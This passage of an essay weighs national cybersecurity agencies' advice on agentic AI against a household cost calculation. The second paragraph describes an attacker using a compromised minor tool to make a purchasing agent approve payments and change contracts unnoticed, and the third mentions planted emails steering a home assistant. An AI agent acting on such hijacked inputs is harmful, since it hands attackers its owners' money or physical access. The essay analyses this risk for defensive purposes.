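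Six agencies from five countries followed with advice on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also asks organisations to consider simpler solutions, such as dropping a repetitive process of little value.

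The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Privileges do determine the most harm an agent could do, but the expected harm also depends on who can reach the agent and what other tools it has. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can approve payments and change contracts through the agent without setting off an alarm. Someone reviewing the minor tool alone would have rated it low-risk, because its danger came from the agent's other powers.

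A cautious reader of this advice would probably not let an assistant open a front door on its own, since an open door is hardly low-risk. The tap or the lock-only version would be easier to defend. The advice therefore agrees with the calculation for this household, with the advantage that it doesn't require an estimate of how many planted emails will arrive. It is also better suited to places where a failure could kill people. The hospital association AHA (2025) recommended the earlier guidance to hospitals that use AI in heating, ventilation and life-safety systems, where a $5,000 loss would be a poor measure of severity.

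But a general rule can't account for how much a particular person needs the power. An owner who cannot get out of bed may depend on the assistant to let in her carers at night, when she is asleep or too ill to tap a phone. If that is worth $2,000 a year to her, full control is a reasonable choice even with 20 planted emails a year.
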